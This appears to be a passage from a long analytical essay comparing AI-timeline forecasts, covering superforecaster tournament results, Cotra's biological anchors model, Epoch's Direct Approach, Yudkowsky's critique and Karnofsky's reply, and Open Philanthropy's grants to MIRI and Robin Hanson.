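The institute surveyed participants again between November 2022 and February 2023, this time without discussion or rewards for accuracy. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* compares several measures, drawn from the tournament and this survey, of when AI might become very powerful. The experts in this table are those who specialise in AI.

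| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Transformative AI by 2070 (survey) | 3.75% | 15% |
| AGI by 2070 (survey) | 13% | 20% |
| Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists by 2050 | 20.5% | 46% |
| Median year of "advanced AI" | 2060 | 2046 |

The survey defined transformative AI as having arrived if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a year. AGI meant cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or AI that changed the world to a similar degree. "Advanced AI" had to pass a two-hour Turing test against a judge trying to expose it, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems from job interviews and learn a difficult Atari game within 100 hours of play.

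The superforecasters' estimates were far from those of the funder's models on nearly all of these questions. Cotra's median date for transformative AI was 2040 by the time the tournament closed. Davidson had tentatively put the chance of explosive growth (above 30% a year) this century at 30%, assuming sufficiently advanced AI. Superforecasters put the chance of growth above just 15% a year by 2100 at 3%, although they were not told to assume such AI.

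The superforecasters also thought AI would be less dangerous if it did arrive. When the question assumed AGI or transformative AI by 2070, their estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 rose more than fourfold, to above 1.5%. The judges of Open Philanthropy's 2023 essay contest, also assuming AGI by 2070, put the chance of existential catastrophe at between 5% and 50%. Existential catastrophe is a wider category than extinction because it includes a permanent loss of human control. Even so, the superforecasters' later expected date for AI explains only part of the difference between them and the funder's staff.

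The answers are inconsistent. Superforecasters gave a 3.75% chance that growth would pass 15% by 2070, but only a 3% chance by 2100. About 38% of them agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, while only 26% gave it at least even odds by 2070. Only 23 AI experts answered the survey questions, and only five answered the one about Bostrom. The figures show wide disagreement with Open Philanthropy, but differences of a few percentage points between individual figures mean little.

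### The superforecasters' inputs in Cotra's model

Some tournament questions matched the three trends in the second half of Cotra's model: the price of computation, the cost of the largest training run and the efficiency of algorithms. Just over 30 superforecasters answered each one. Hadshar took their median answers, worked out the growth rates these implied and entered them in Cotra's spreadsheet. No question covered how much compute transformative AI would need, so Hadshar left Cotra's six anchors and their weights unchanged.

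| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 |
| Time for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Time for that cost to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

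With the superforecasters' inputs, the median date for transformative AI moves from 2050 to about 2090:

| Inputs | Compute affordable by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's best guess | 8% | 46% | 78% | 2050 |
| Superforecasters, most aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | about 2065 |
| Superforecasters, median | 3% | 20% | 60% | about 2090 |
| Superforecasters, most conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | after 2100 |

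Hadshar's post on timelines gives about 2080 for the median row, but 2090 is the better figure, because the spreadsheet's probabilities of 35% by 2070 and 60% by 2100 put the 50% mark close to 2088. The tournament's experts gave inputs about a factor of ten closer to Cotra's, but the resulting dates were similar. Only their most aggressive inputs gave an earlier date than hers, with a 51% chance by 2050.

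According to Hadshar, growth in spending makes the most difference, followed by the price of computation. To see why, suppose that on one path through the model, transformative AI needs 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 methods and Cotra's limit on the gain from algorithms is a thousandfold.

On the superforecasters' trend, algorithms reach that limit in 2036, after which a developer still has to pay for 10³² operations. In 2024, $35 million buys about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, one four-millionth of that number. Each decade, spending grows 2.3-fold and a dollar buys 5.4 times as much compute, so the number of operations a developer can afford grows about twelvefold. At that rate, reaching 10³² takes six decades. In Cotra's figures, the starting amount of compute is 155 times as large and grows 256-fold every decade.

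| Inputs | Year the run becomes affordable |
|---|---|
| All Cotra's (with algorithms halving the requirement every 2.5 years) | 2044 |
| Superforecasters', but with Cotra's growth in spending | 2058 |
| Superforecasters', but with Cotra's fall in prices | 2066 |
| All the superforecasters' | about 2085 |

This path reproduces the forty-year shift in the full model. It also explains why it made so little difference that the superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did. At her slower rate, algorithms would reach the limit in 2045 instead of 2036, but the run would still become affordable in about 2085. In the full model, Hadshar likewise found that slowing the superforecasters' algorithmic trend by a factor of 1.7 barely changed the results. Without a limit on the gain from algorithms, the superforecasters' date on this path would be 2054, so the late date depends on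 Cotra's limit as well as on their pessimism about money and chips.

### Why the inputs differed

Part of the disagreement about hardware comes from the wording of the tournament's question. The question was about the retail price of a widely used chip, while Cotra allowed for the two- to threefold discounts that large companies get. She also expected chips designed for AI to become more efficient in ways the question did not cover. For the longer run, she put more weight on new technologies such as optical computing, though she called her hardware forecasts the ones most likely to be "knowably mistaken".

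Cotra and the tournament participants disagreed more about spending. Cotra started with what a company could afford if it believed it was close to building transformative AI. The largest technology companies had $50–100 billion in cash and market values near $1 trillion, and she thought they could borrow up to half of that value. From this she estimated that a company might spend $100 billion on the final training run in 2040. Many participants instead multiplied the cost of existing training runs by a modest amount. They argued that costs had stayed near $10 million for several years, that technology companies were cutting budgets, and that a shortage of text would limit the size of language models.

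The forecasters' approach gives strangely low costs when extended. A cost of $35 million that doubles every 8.4 years reaches only about $300 million in 2050 and $5 billion in 2085. Microsoft had already invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, partly as computing power, so larger budgets were available when the forecasters gave these answers.

### Why the superforecasters' own dates were later

Even with the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives a 35% chance that the compute for transformative AI will be affordable by 2070. The superforecasters themselves gave a 3.75% chance of transformative AI by that year. Hadshar warns against reading the 2090 date as their opinion, since their comments suggest they would have rejected Cotra's assumptions, especially her estimate of how much compute is enough.

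In their written arguments, teams gave several reasons for doubting that compute is enough. Hadshar reports that they expected current methods to stop improving with scale and further progress to need new breakthroughs. Some thought the last stretch before general intelligence could be the hardest. Others mentioned a lack of training data, economic crises, deliberate slowdowns, or a catastrophe before AI was ready. They also pointed to the poor record of earlier AI forecasts. One team suggested that we might live in a simulation that does not allow AGI.

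Much of the remaining difference comes from the definition. A world in which AI could replace all human labour would clearly meet Cotra's standard of change as great as the industrial revolution, but the survey required measured growth above 15% in a single year. Dividing 3.75% by 13% suggests that superforecasters gave less than a one in three chance of growth that fast even if AGI arrived by 2070. They therefore disagreed with Davidson about the economics of AI as well as with Cotra about when it would arrive.

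### The same test with Epoch's Direct Approach

Hadshar repeated the exercise for Epoch's Direct Approach, with advice from Epoch's staff. Hadshar replaced the trends in spending and algorithms but kept Epoch's hardware prices and compute requirement.

| | Epoch's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Yearly growth in spending | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
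| Yearly gain from algorithms | 1.6- to 4.5-fold | 1.2- to 1.6-fold | 1.4- to 1.7-fold |
| Median date for transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Probability by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |

Spending growth again had the largest effect, this time closely followed by algorithms. The superforecasters had expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra did in Open Philanthropy's model, but Epoch, an Open Philanthropy grantee, measured even faster improvement. Some of the difference is due to timing, because Epoch used research that came out after the tournament closed.

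The model's 53% chance by 2070 is even further from the superforecasters' own 3.75% than the result from Cotra's model was. Epoch and the Forecasting Research Institute both contradicted Open Philanthropy's forecasts, but their forecasts of when transformative AI would arrive differed more from each other than either did from Cotra's.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The superforecasters clearly underestimated spending. Their median forecast for the largest training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, but Epoch estimates that a developer had already spent $60 million on one in 2023. Two years before the tournament, Cotra had forecast a $1 billion training run by 2025. She became somewhat less confident in that forecast in 2022, after technology shares fell, but Astral Codex Ten's 2026 review found that it had been close.

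On hardware, Epoch's 2023 estimate was 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, six times the superforecasters' figure for 2024 and outside their 90% interval. Cotra's figure was also too low, but much closer. On algorithms, the superforecasters' halving time of 1.6 years was closer than Cotra's to Epoch's measurements of eight or nine months, but still too long.

*What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which the institute published later, checks the forecasts that had come due by mid-2025. It covers 38 questions, including four on AI. Three of these were about standard tests: MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU, which covers many academic subjects; and QuALITY, which tests the understanding of long texts. The fourth was about AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

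| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both were too optimistic about climate technology. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Individual members of both groups also did worse than a simple rule that extends the current trend.

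The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the short-range questions and their estimates of existential risk. The errors about AI weaken the superforecasters' case that advanced AI will arrive late, because several of their arguments relied on progress slowing soon. They are weaker evidence about extinction, which also depends on whether people can control advanced AI.

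### Few minds changed

The tournament was meant to test whether good arguments would bring the two sides together, and they hardly did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. By the end, AI experts disagreed more among themselves about when advanced AI would arrive, while superforecasters had moved closer together.

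Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views because no one was likely to prove them wrong about the distant future soon. As support, they report that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme answers on long-range questions but not on short-range ones. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

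Participants offered simpler explanations. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast and then often waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time they had forgotten the reasoning. Most teammates were identified only by anonymous usernames. Another participant had wanted to set up calls to discuss the underlying assumptions.

The experts agreed with Open Philanthropy more closely than the superforecasters did, but this is weak independent support for its views because of who took part. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about AI is common in that movement, and Open Philanthropy is one of its leading funders. Half of the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may well have been unusually interested in existential risk.

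In a later study, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed especially strongly about AI risk. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Participants looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds the most, instead of trying to settle the disagreement directly.

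### The grants and the prize

Open Philanthropy did not pay for the tournament, which is relevant to the later claim that superforecasters had guessed what the funder wanted. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022. In December, Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to the institute, totalling $6.3 million over three years, for its future research. The institute published the results in July 2023 and then the posts that tested Cotra's model. When Open Philanthropy gave out the awards in its essay contest later that year, it also gave the institute a separate $75,000 prize for "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview".

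The forecasters answered before the grants were made, but the institute published their answers afterwards. It could have left out the comparison with Cotra's model, which took extra work and drew attention to how much the superforecasters disagreed with its funder. It also published forecasts that weakened the case for AI safety spending, which neither the Direct Approach nor GATE had done. The prize was only about 1% of the size of the grants, so it matters less as a financial reward than as public evidence that Open Philanthropy's staff had read the results and wanted other people to read them.

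This still differs from Erdil's contradiction because the institute reported what other people believed and did not have to argue that they were right. A grantee may find it easier to publish unwelcome survey results than to reach such a conclusion itself and publish it.

### The later panels

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year monthly survey of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The institute often asks them to predict what the panel itself will judge to have happened, and their answers are easy to misreport. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected its report after readers found that it had presented one of these answers as a direct forecast.

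Since then, superforecasters have moved a long way towards Open Philanthropy's dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports results from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as commercially available AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals at nearly all non-physical work, for no more than five times the cost of a human. The median superforecaster gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100 and, if so, a median year of 2047. Together these imply about a 40% chance by 2047, whereas superforecasters in the earlier survey had given AGI a 13% chance by 2070. The participants and definitions differ, but hardly enough to explain such a large change.

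Experts on the panel gave the same 80% and a median of 2050, so the superforecasters no longer predict a later date than the experts. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the superforecasters also raised their estimates of AI's effect on society by 2040 about twice as much as the experts did. The superforecasters' most common expectation is now that AI will be a "technology of the century", on a par with electricity.

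These forecasts have still been too slow. Superforecasters expected that by the end of 2026, AI would complete software tasks that take people 3.5 hours, with 80% success. Before the survey closed, METR reported that a model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would help solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution that its AI agents had found to one of these problems, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

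Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with what happened in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed that by July. But most forecasters had expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right. So far, the superforecasters' doubts about explosive economic growth have been much more accurate than their doubts about AI's capabilities.

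Their successors on the panel also still differ widely from the funder's staff on the size of the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of the world's population, as its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains. Experts put the chance at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The institute now also collects such forecasts from AI models and considers the best models nearly as accurate as superforecasters.

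## Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI against the biological anchors report

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought Open Philanthropy's staff expected advanced AI too late and feared it too little, the opposite of the superforecasters' view. Between 2016 and 2020, Open Philanthropy recommended nearly $15 million in grants to his Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In December 2021, he published a long attack on Cotra's biological anchors report. Epoch AI later revised parts of Cotra's framework, but Yudkowsky rejected the whole model.

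### Five grants and many reservations

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute and turned to full-time technical research in 2013. Its main programme, agent foundations, was highly theoretical. For example, its researchers studied how a computer should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove.

| Award date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $500,000 | General support for one year |
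| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | General support over three years |
| June 2018 | $150,000 | Stipends for programmers moving into AI safety |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | General support over two years, including money added that November |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | General support over two years |

The date of the first award comes from Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. MIRI (2016) called the award the largest grant it had ever received. The grant covered about a quarter of MIRI's yearly budget of $2 million.

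Open Philanthropy found MIRI's research hard to judge, so it arranged a long review before making the grant. MIRI picked five of its best results from the previous 18 months. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics reviewed most of them, and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours studying the research agenda. The reviewers mostly thought the work was difficult but unimpressive. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not the research was going well, because they had too little time to discuss it.

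The advisers also agreed that this research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. By their reasoning, short timelines weakened the case for MIRI's main programme.

Open Philanthropy could see a case for giving MIRI anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more researchers. It chose $500,000, roughly what it expected to give strong academic groups, as the figure that would "most accurately signal our attitude toward MIRI". It worried that MIRI's undiplomatic style had put mainstream researchers off AI safety, and that MIRI had little experience of machine learning. But it thought it might have misjudged MIRI's research, and wanted to recognise MIRI's early work on how to give AI the right goals.

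Open Philanthropy also saw MIRI's pessimism as a reason to fund it. It observed that MIRI thought catastrophic accidents unusually likely and had little hope of finding general safety measures. Open Philanthropy believed the field would benefit from people who looked for ways that standard approaches could fail.

Open Philanthropy had planned to reassess MIRI after two years, but it increased its support after one. According to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017*, the main reason was that an outstanding machine learning researcher had reviewed one of MIRI's results very positively. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in the field by then, so a large grant to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement. Most of its advisers' arguments still left it sceptical, but it now aimed to provide about half of MIRI's budget.

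A committee set the amounts of the 2019 and 2020 grants by combining its members' judgements, and Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the same basic advantages and drawbacks as before. MIRI (2020) calculated that Open Philanthropy would supply about $4.4 million a year, or 60% of MIRI's expected spending in 2020 and 2021. Ben Delo, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, was to provide $1.46 million of the 2020 grant. MIRI's *April 2020 Newsletter* (2020) explains that Open Philanthropy then ended its partnership with him and other funders covered his share.

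### Yudkowsky's essay

Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) is an imaginary conversation between himself, earlier forecasters and a character called OpenPhil. He argues that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. He says forecasters can graph only the first of these. In his view, the human brain shows how much computation evolution needed, but engineers will use very different methods.

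He compared this with forecasting AGI from power consumption. A brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would conclude that AGI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. Anyone who knows how neurons and chips use energy can see that the comparison is useless. Yudkowsky argued that brains and AI differ just as much in how they use computation, and that people take the comparison of computation seriously only because they know so little about how either one uses it.

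Yudkowsky then gave examples of earlier forecasts that had failed. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ operations per second and predicted strong AI for about 2010, when he expected supercomputers to match the brain's speed. They did so in 2008, but strong AI did not follow. Around 2006, someone on the internet tried to correct Moravec's mistake by estimating that evolution had used about 10⁴³ operations to design the brain, which made AGI look very distant. Yudkowsky thought Cotra had made the same kind of correction with another biological quantity.

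Cotra had allowed for better algorithms, but Yudkowsky expected researchers to find different methods instead of steadily making the current ones more efficient. He applied her rate of improvement to the past, where it implied that algorithms had become about 50 times as efficient between 2006 and 2021. The methods of 2006 should then have been able to match any AI of 2021 with 50 times the computing power, yet researchers in 2006 could barely train networks more than a few layers deep. Similarly, networks that predated the transformer should have matched GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with only twice the computing power.

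Later evidence supports him on this point. In the experiments that Epoch's newsletter described in 2026, the transformer's advantage over an older design grew with scale.

The essay is less clear about why Cotra's date should be too late. The OpenPhil character points out that if her estimate is an upper limit, it contains information about the date, and if it isn't, nobody can know that it is too high. Yudkowsky accepted that there was "some justice to that" and separated his two claims. He held that biological estimates provide very little information about when AGI will arrive, and he separately expected it sooner than Cotra did.

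For readers who still wanted a biological estimate, Yudkowsky suggested a range from the computation used by evolution to the computation used by one brain. He argued that someone who knew nothing about intelligence would have to repeat evolution, but that current training methods had already reduced the requirement by ten orders of magnitude and new discoveries should reduce it further. He did not put much faith in this argument himself, and described it as a way for people to make mostly the same mistakes and get a slightly better answer.

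He also noted that Cotra's own median, rounded to 2050, was 30 years after her report. The writer Charles Platt had joked decades earlier that forecasters always put strong AI 30 years away. Yudkowsky suspected that uncertain inputs, such as the rate of algorithmic progress, made it easy to reach a date that sounded reasonable.

### Why he gave no rival forecast

Yudkowsky wrote that he had never forced himself to name a median year. He feared that any probabilities he stated would be worse than his intuitions, and thought that dwelling on dates was bad for people's mental health. But he admitted that his behaviour implied a median well before 2050.

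Yudkowsky's lack of a detailed forecast is consistent with his main argument. He thought people could seldom time a new technology until about two years before it arrived, so giving a detailed forecast would have meant claiming knowledge that he didn't think anyone had. The lack of one also makes his view hard to score. If AGI arrives in 2028 or 2045, he can say that he expected it before 2050, but nobody can check how much probability he gave to either date.

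In the essay, a character called Humbali tells Yudkowsky that if he is uncertain, he should move his estimate towards Open Philanthropy's. Yudkowsky replies with the example of a forecast whose median is 50,000 years away. It implies about 99% confidence that AGI will not arrive in the next thousand years, even though its wide spread looks like humility. He argues that no forecast is a neutral default for everyone who is unsure, and he sees no reason to treat Open Philanthropy's as one.

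Humbali was based partly on a real encounter. Yudkowsky had met an effective altruist who seemed puzzled and even offended that he was not adjusting his views towards the funder's. He said that Open Philanthropy itself did not argue this way and had mostly kept to the substance of the question. His account is evidence of social pressure to agree with a major funder, even when the funder doesn't ask for it. Four years later he made the more serious charge that the funder's beliefs about timelines had affected its grants.

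### Karnofsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky answered later that month in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). He argued that Yudkowsky had mostly attacked assumptions Cotra did not make, such as that developers would build transformative AI with the methods of 2020. She had estimated when one very expensive method would become affordable, and AI would arrive sooner if someone found a cheaper one. New methods were therefore a reason to treat her date as a rough upper limit, as she had written.

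An upper limit is useful only if the expensive method would work, and Yudkowsky doubted that it would. He suspected that a much larger version of GPT-3, trained the same way, would stop improving at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. Karnofsky thought something fairly similar would probably succeed, given decades of further work. Progress since then supports Karnofsky's view, although developers have added training methods that Yudkowsky's prediction did not cover.

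But Karnofsky did not fully answer the complaint that Cotra's date was too late. If the method gives an upper limit, the median should be earlier. Cotra recognised this, but she thought other problems, such as a lack of suitable training data, might cancel it out, so she treated the result as "a rough central estimate". Karnofsky, cautious about the burden of proof, moved his own median later still, to about 2060. Both adjustments were judgement calls that made the forecast later than the upper-limit argument would suggest.

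Karnofsky also rejected the comparison with electricity. He would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI improved reliably as it used more power and had begun to recognise images and speech as its power use approached the brain's. Computation had such a record, which is a good reason to measure it but doesn't show that AI needs as much of it as the brain does.

Karnofsky thought Moravec had done rather well. Yudkowsky seemed to expect AGI between about 2025 and 2040, and if he was right, Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020 was impressively close for a technology that most people thought was nowhere in sight. Karnofsky also doubted Platt's rule. When Matthew Barnett, who later helped create the Direct Approach, fitted a trend to past forecasts, it implied that a forecast made in 2020 would look more than 30 years ahead. The trend came closer to Platt's rule only after Barnett removed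 every prediction later than 2100, which he called an arbitrary choice.

Karnofsky conceded that Cotra's model need not change the minds of people who expected AI soon for other reasons. He valued it mainly as a reply to the common belief that transformative AI was too far away to worry about. Yudkowsky had never held that belief, so the two men disagreed less about what the model could prove than the essay's tone suggests.

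### Scott Alexander's first assessment

In his 2022 review, Astral Codex Ten's Scott Alexander found two of Yudkowsky's arguments most persuasive: that forecasters should not use biological anchors at all, and that sudden changes of method were more realistic than steady progress. He imagined a Victorian scientist who knows that the moon travels through space and extrapolates the growth of ships to predict when one will be as big as the moon. Alexander deliberately adjusted the numbers so that the first spaceship arrives in 2052, the median year in Cotra's model.

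However, the discussion under Yudkowsky's essay made Alexander more sympathetic to Cotra. Carl Shulman, a researcher with links to both MIRI and Open Philanthropy, pointed out that computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of people working on AI by only a few. This suggested that hardware had driven most of the progress, perhaps because researchers discover new methods once they have enough computing power to try them.

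Paul Christiano, who had helped Cotra with her report, gave an example from chess. A team with modern software could have won the 1995 computer championship while spending about 50 times less on computation than the winner did. A team with modern hardware instead could have spent over 1,000 times less. But the comparison changes if the goal is to reach the 2015 standard of play, which old software could hardly do on any hardware. This supports Yudkowsky's view.

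Alexander gave Cotra's report slightly more than zero weight. It agreed with what he already believed, so he hardly changed his mind. He did not move towards Yudkowsky's position either, because Yudkowsky had offered only "a black box with 'EARLY' scrawled on it". Alexander also doubted that choosing between them mattered much for funding, since he thought promising research could get money whether it would take five years or thirty.

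### A wrong number or a wrong method?

Alexander returned to the question in his February 2026 retrospective, where he blamed the report's error on Cotra's low estimate of algorithmic progress. According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson's successor to her model gives 2030 when run with Epoch's newer figures, close to what many forecasters now expect. Alexander took this as a sign that the method was largely sound apart from that one estimate.

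Alexander found that Yudkowsky had been wrong about how progress would happen, because no new approach had made Cotra's calculation irrelevant. The closest candidate was the shift around 2024 to models that use more computation to reason before they answer, but Alexander thought this was too small to explain her error. He did agree with Yudkowsky about the direction of the error. Yudkowsky had expected AGI before 2050 because either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would look for something better, and the first seemed to be happening.

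A critic replied on LessWrong, a forum founded by Yudkowsky, that the method was still flawed. Rough estimates can work well when each input is off by only a factor of two, because some of the errors cancel out. With five such inputs, the result is typically off by less than a factor of five. But if the forecaster does not understand one of the inputs at all, the result could be off by any amount. Averaging several anchors doesn't help if the same poor reasoning produced them all, and the critic thought that counting the computation of nematode worms was a clear sign of this.

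The critic also argued that reasoning models were the kind of change Yudkowsky had predicted. GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, while each earlier generation had needed about a hundred times as much as the one before. Another reader answered that this change had added roughly two years of progress but could not continue for long, because reasoning soon costs more than hiring people.

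The distinction between a wrong number and a wrong method is less clear than either side suggests. Epoch's rate of algorithmic progress includes major changes such as the transformer as well as small refinements, so using it in Cotra's model accounts for some of the jumps that Yudkowsky said a steady trend would miss. But it was possible to spot her error without rejecting her approach. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety group Apollo Research correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed, though he had two more years of data. So far, the corrected date of 2030 agrees only with current forecasts, which could also be wrong.

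A reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure had determined Cotra's forecast in advance. If she had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, she might have changed another input until the date sounded reasonable again. Someone who appears to be Alexander replied that this was unlikely, because she had only one suitable study to work from and even its unadjusted rate would have given a date that was much too late. The reader pointed out that Cotra's 2022 update included about five changes that brought her date forward, none of which was simply faster algorithmic progress, so she could have reached an earlier date in 2020. The reader did not accuse her of dishonesty and admitted that the theory was hard to test. If the theory were right, pressure to sound reasonable would have affected the funder's own analyst, who did not depend on a grant.

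### MIRI's funding after the essay

Open Philanthropy made all five grants before Cotra released her report in September 2020. The last one covered 2020 and 2021, so Yudkowsky's essay came out just as the funding was due to end. As of 2025, Open Philanthropy's grant pages showed no later grant to MIRI.

MIRI gives reasons other than the essay why it might not have received more money, although this could look like a punishment for publishing it. MIRI (2024) explains that it began scaling back its technical research in late 2020, a year before the essay. It had received major support in 2020 and 2021 and had smaller plans, so it did not need to raise more. From 2023 it turned to warning the public and governments. By 2024 it believed that AI was extremely likely to cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction unless governments suspended work on the most advanced systems.

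Any later application to Open Philanthropy would therefore have been for very different work. MIRI wrote in 2024 that it did not know how many of the funders who had supported its research in 2019 would support its new strategy. Open Philanthropy had doubted the value of MIRI's research since 2016. It had also complained about how MIRI communicated, which would matter more now that MIRI focused on communication.

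MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, and still expected to end 2024 with $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years. In December 2025 it held its first fundraiser in six years, with a goal of $6 million. According to MIRI (2025), the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another AI safety donor, offered to match the first $1.6 million. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (MIRI, 2026) reports a total of $3.4 million, including the match. This was a little over half the goal, but still MIRI's best fundraising result ever.

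The dates and amounts of the grants are documented, as are Open Philanthropy's early doubts and MIRI's change of strategy. The claim that Yudkowsky lost MIRI a grant by criticising Cotra is inferred from the order of events, and the other explanations are at least as plausible. There is better evidence that private disagreement did not stop the funding, since Open Philanthropy increased its support from $500,000 a year to about $4.4 million while knowing that MIRI was unusually pessimistic about AI. However, Yudkowsky had not yet publicly attacked Open Philanthropy's best-known forecast, so those grants do not show how it would have treated a renewal request after he did.

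## Academic grantees who doubted a fast takeoff

In June 2016, two months before its first grant to MIRI, Open Philanthropy funded Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and one of Yudkowsky's best-known opponents. The two had debated whether AI would suddenly far surpass human abilities, and MIRI published their exchange as a book in 2013. Two other university grantees, the philosopher David Thorstad at Oxford and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown, later published work that cast doubt on a fast takeoff.

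### Robin Hanson's grant

Hanson's grant totaled $277,435 over three years, according to Open Philanthropy's *George Mason University — Research into Future Artificial Intelligence Scenarios*. This includes $12,910 that Open Philanthropy added in July 2017, when the university raised its charge for releasing him from teaching. He was to study a future in which human-level AI comes from the steady accumulation of ordinary software and no single company or state controls it.

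Open Philanthropy knew why Robin Hanson doubted a "hard takeoff". Its *Professor Robin Hanson, Associate Professor of Economics, George Mason University* (2016) records a conversation that April about his reasons. It covers the complexity of the human brain, how complex systems usually improve, and how much advantage an innovation usually gives. All of these affect whether one project could suddenly pull ahead of the rest. For example, if human intelligence depends on a great many separate parts, a developer would need many inventions to match it, and competitors would have time to copy them.

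The staff did not consider Hanson's scenario the most likely. They worried most that they might later decide it had been "foreseeably very unlikely", perhaps because advanced AI turned out to be nothing like other software. But they wanted more careful analysis of possible futures and believed nobody else would fund Hanson's. They also admired *The Age of Em*, his book about a society of emulated human brains, though they disagreed with parts of it.

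Hanson had written the proposal in 2015 for a different funder, the Future of Life Institute, so he did not write it to please Open Philanthropy. George Mason University's *Proposal Budget Summary* allots the money to a quarter of his time during the academic year, half of his summers and a research assistant. He planned to collect models of what software costs to write and how productive it is, and apply them to AI. He expected this kind of AI to arrive less abruptly than brain emulations, because a partial emulation is worth little, while software that does part of a job is useful. Davidson's takeoff model later used a similar idea but still produced a takeoff of only a few years.

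### A test of the automation revolution

Near the end of 2019, Hanson and Keller Scholl, a graduate student, tested the popular claim that AI had begun to transform work. Hanson was responding to a televised debate in which the moderator told presidential candidates that automation could eliminate about a quarter of American jobs within ten years. In *Automation*, Hanson (2019) argued that most revolutions grow out of earlier trends, so a broad study of recent automation might find the first signs of this one.

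In *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, Scholl and Hanson (2019) used 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 types of American job were between 1999 and 2019. They checked how well these reports were predicted by pay, employment, two published measures of vulnerability to automation, and 251 job features from O*NET, a government database of occupations. Hanson (2020) wrote in *No Recent Automation Revolution* that a new kind of technology should have changed the amount and pace of automation and the kinds of job affected.

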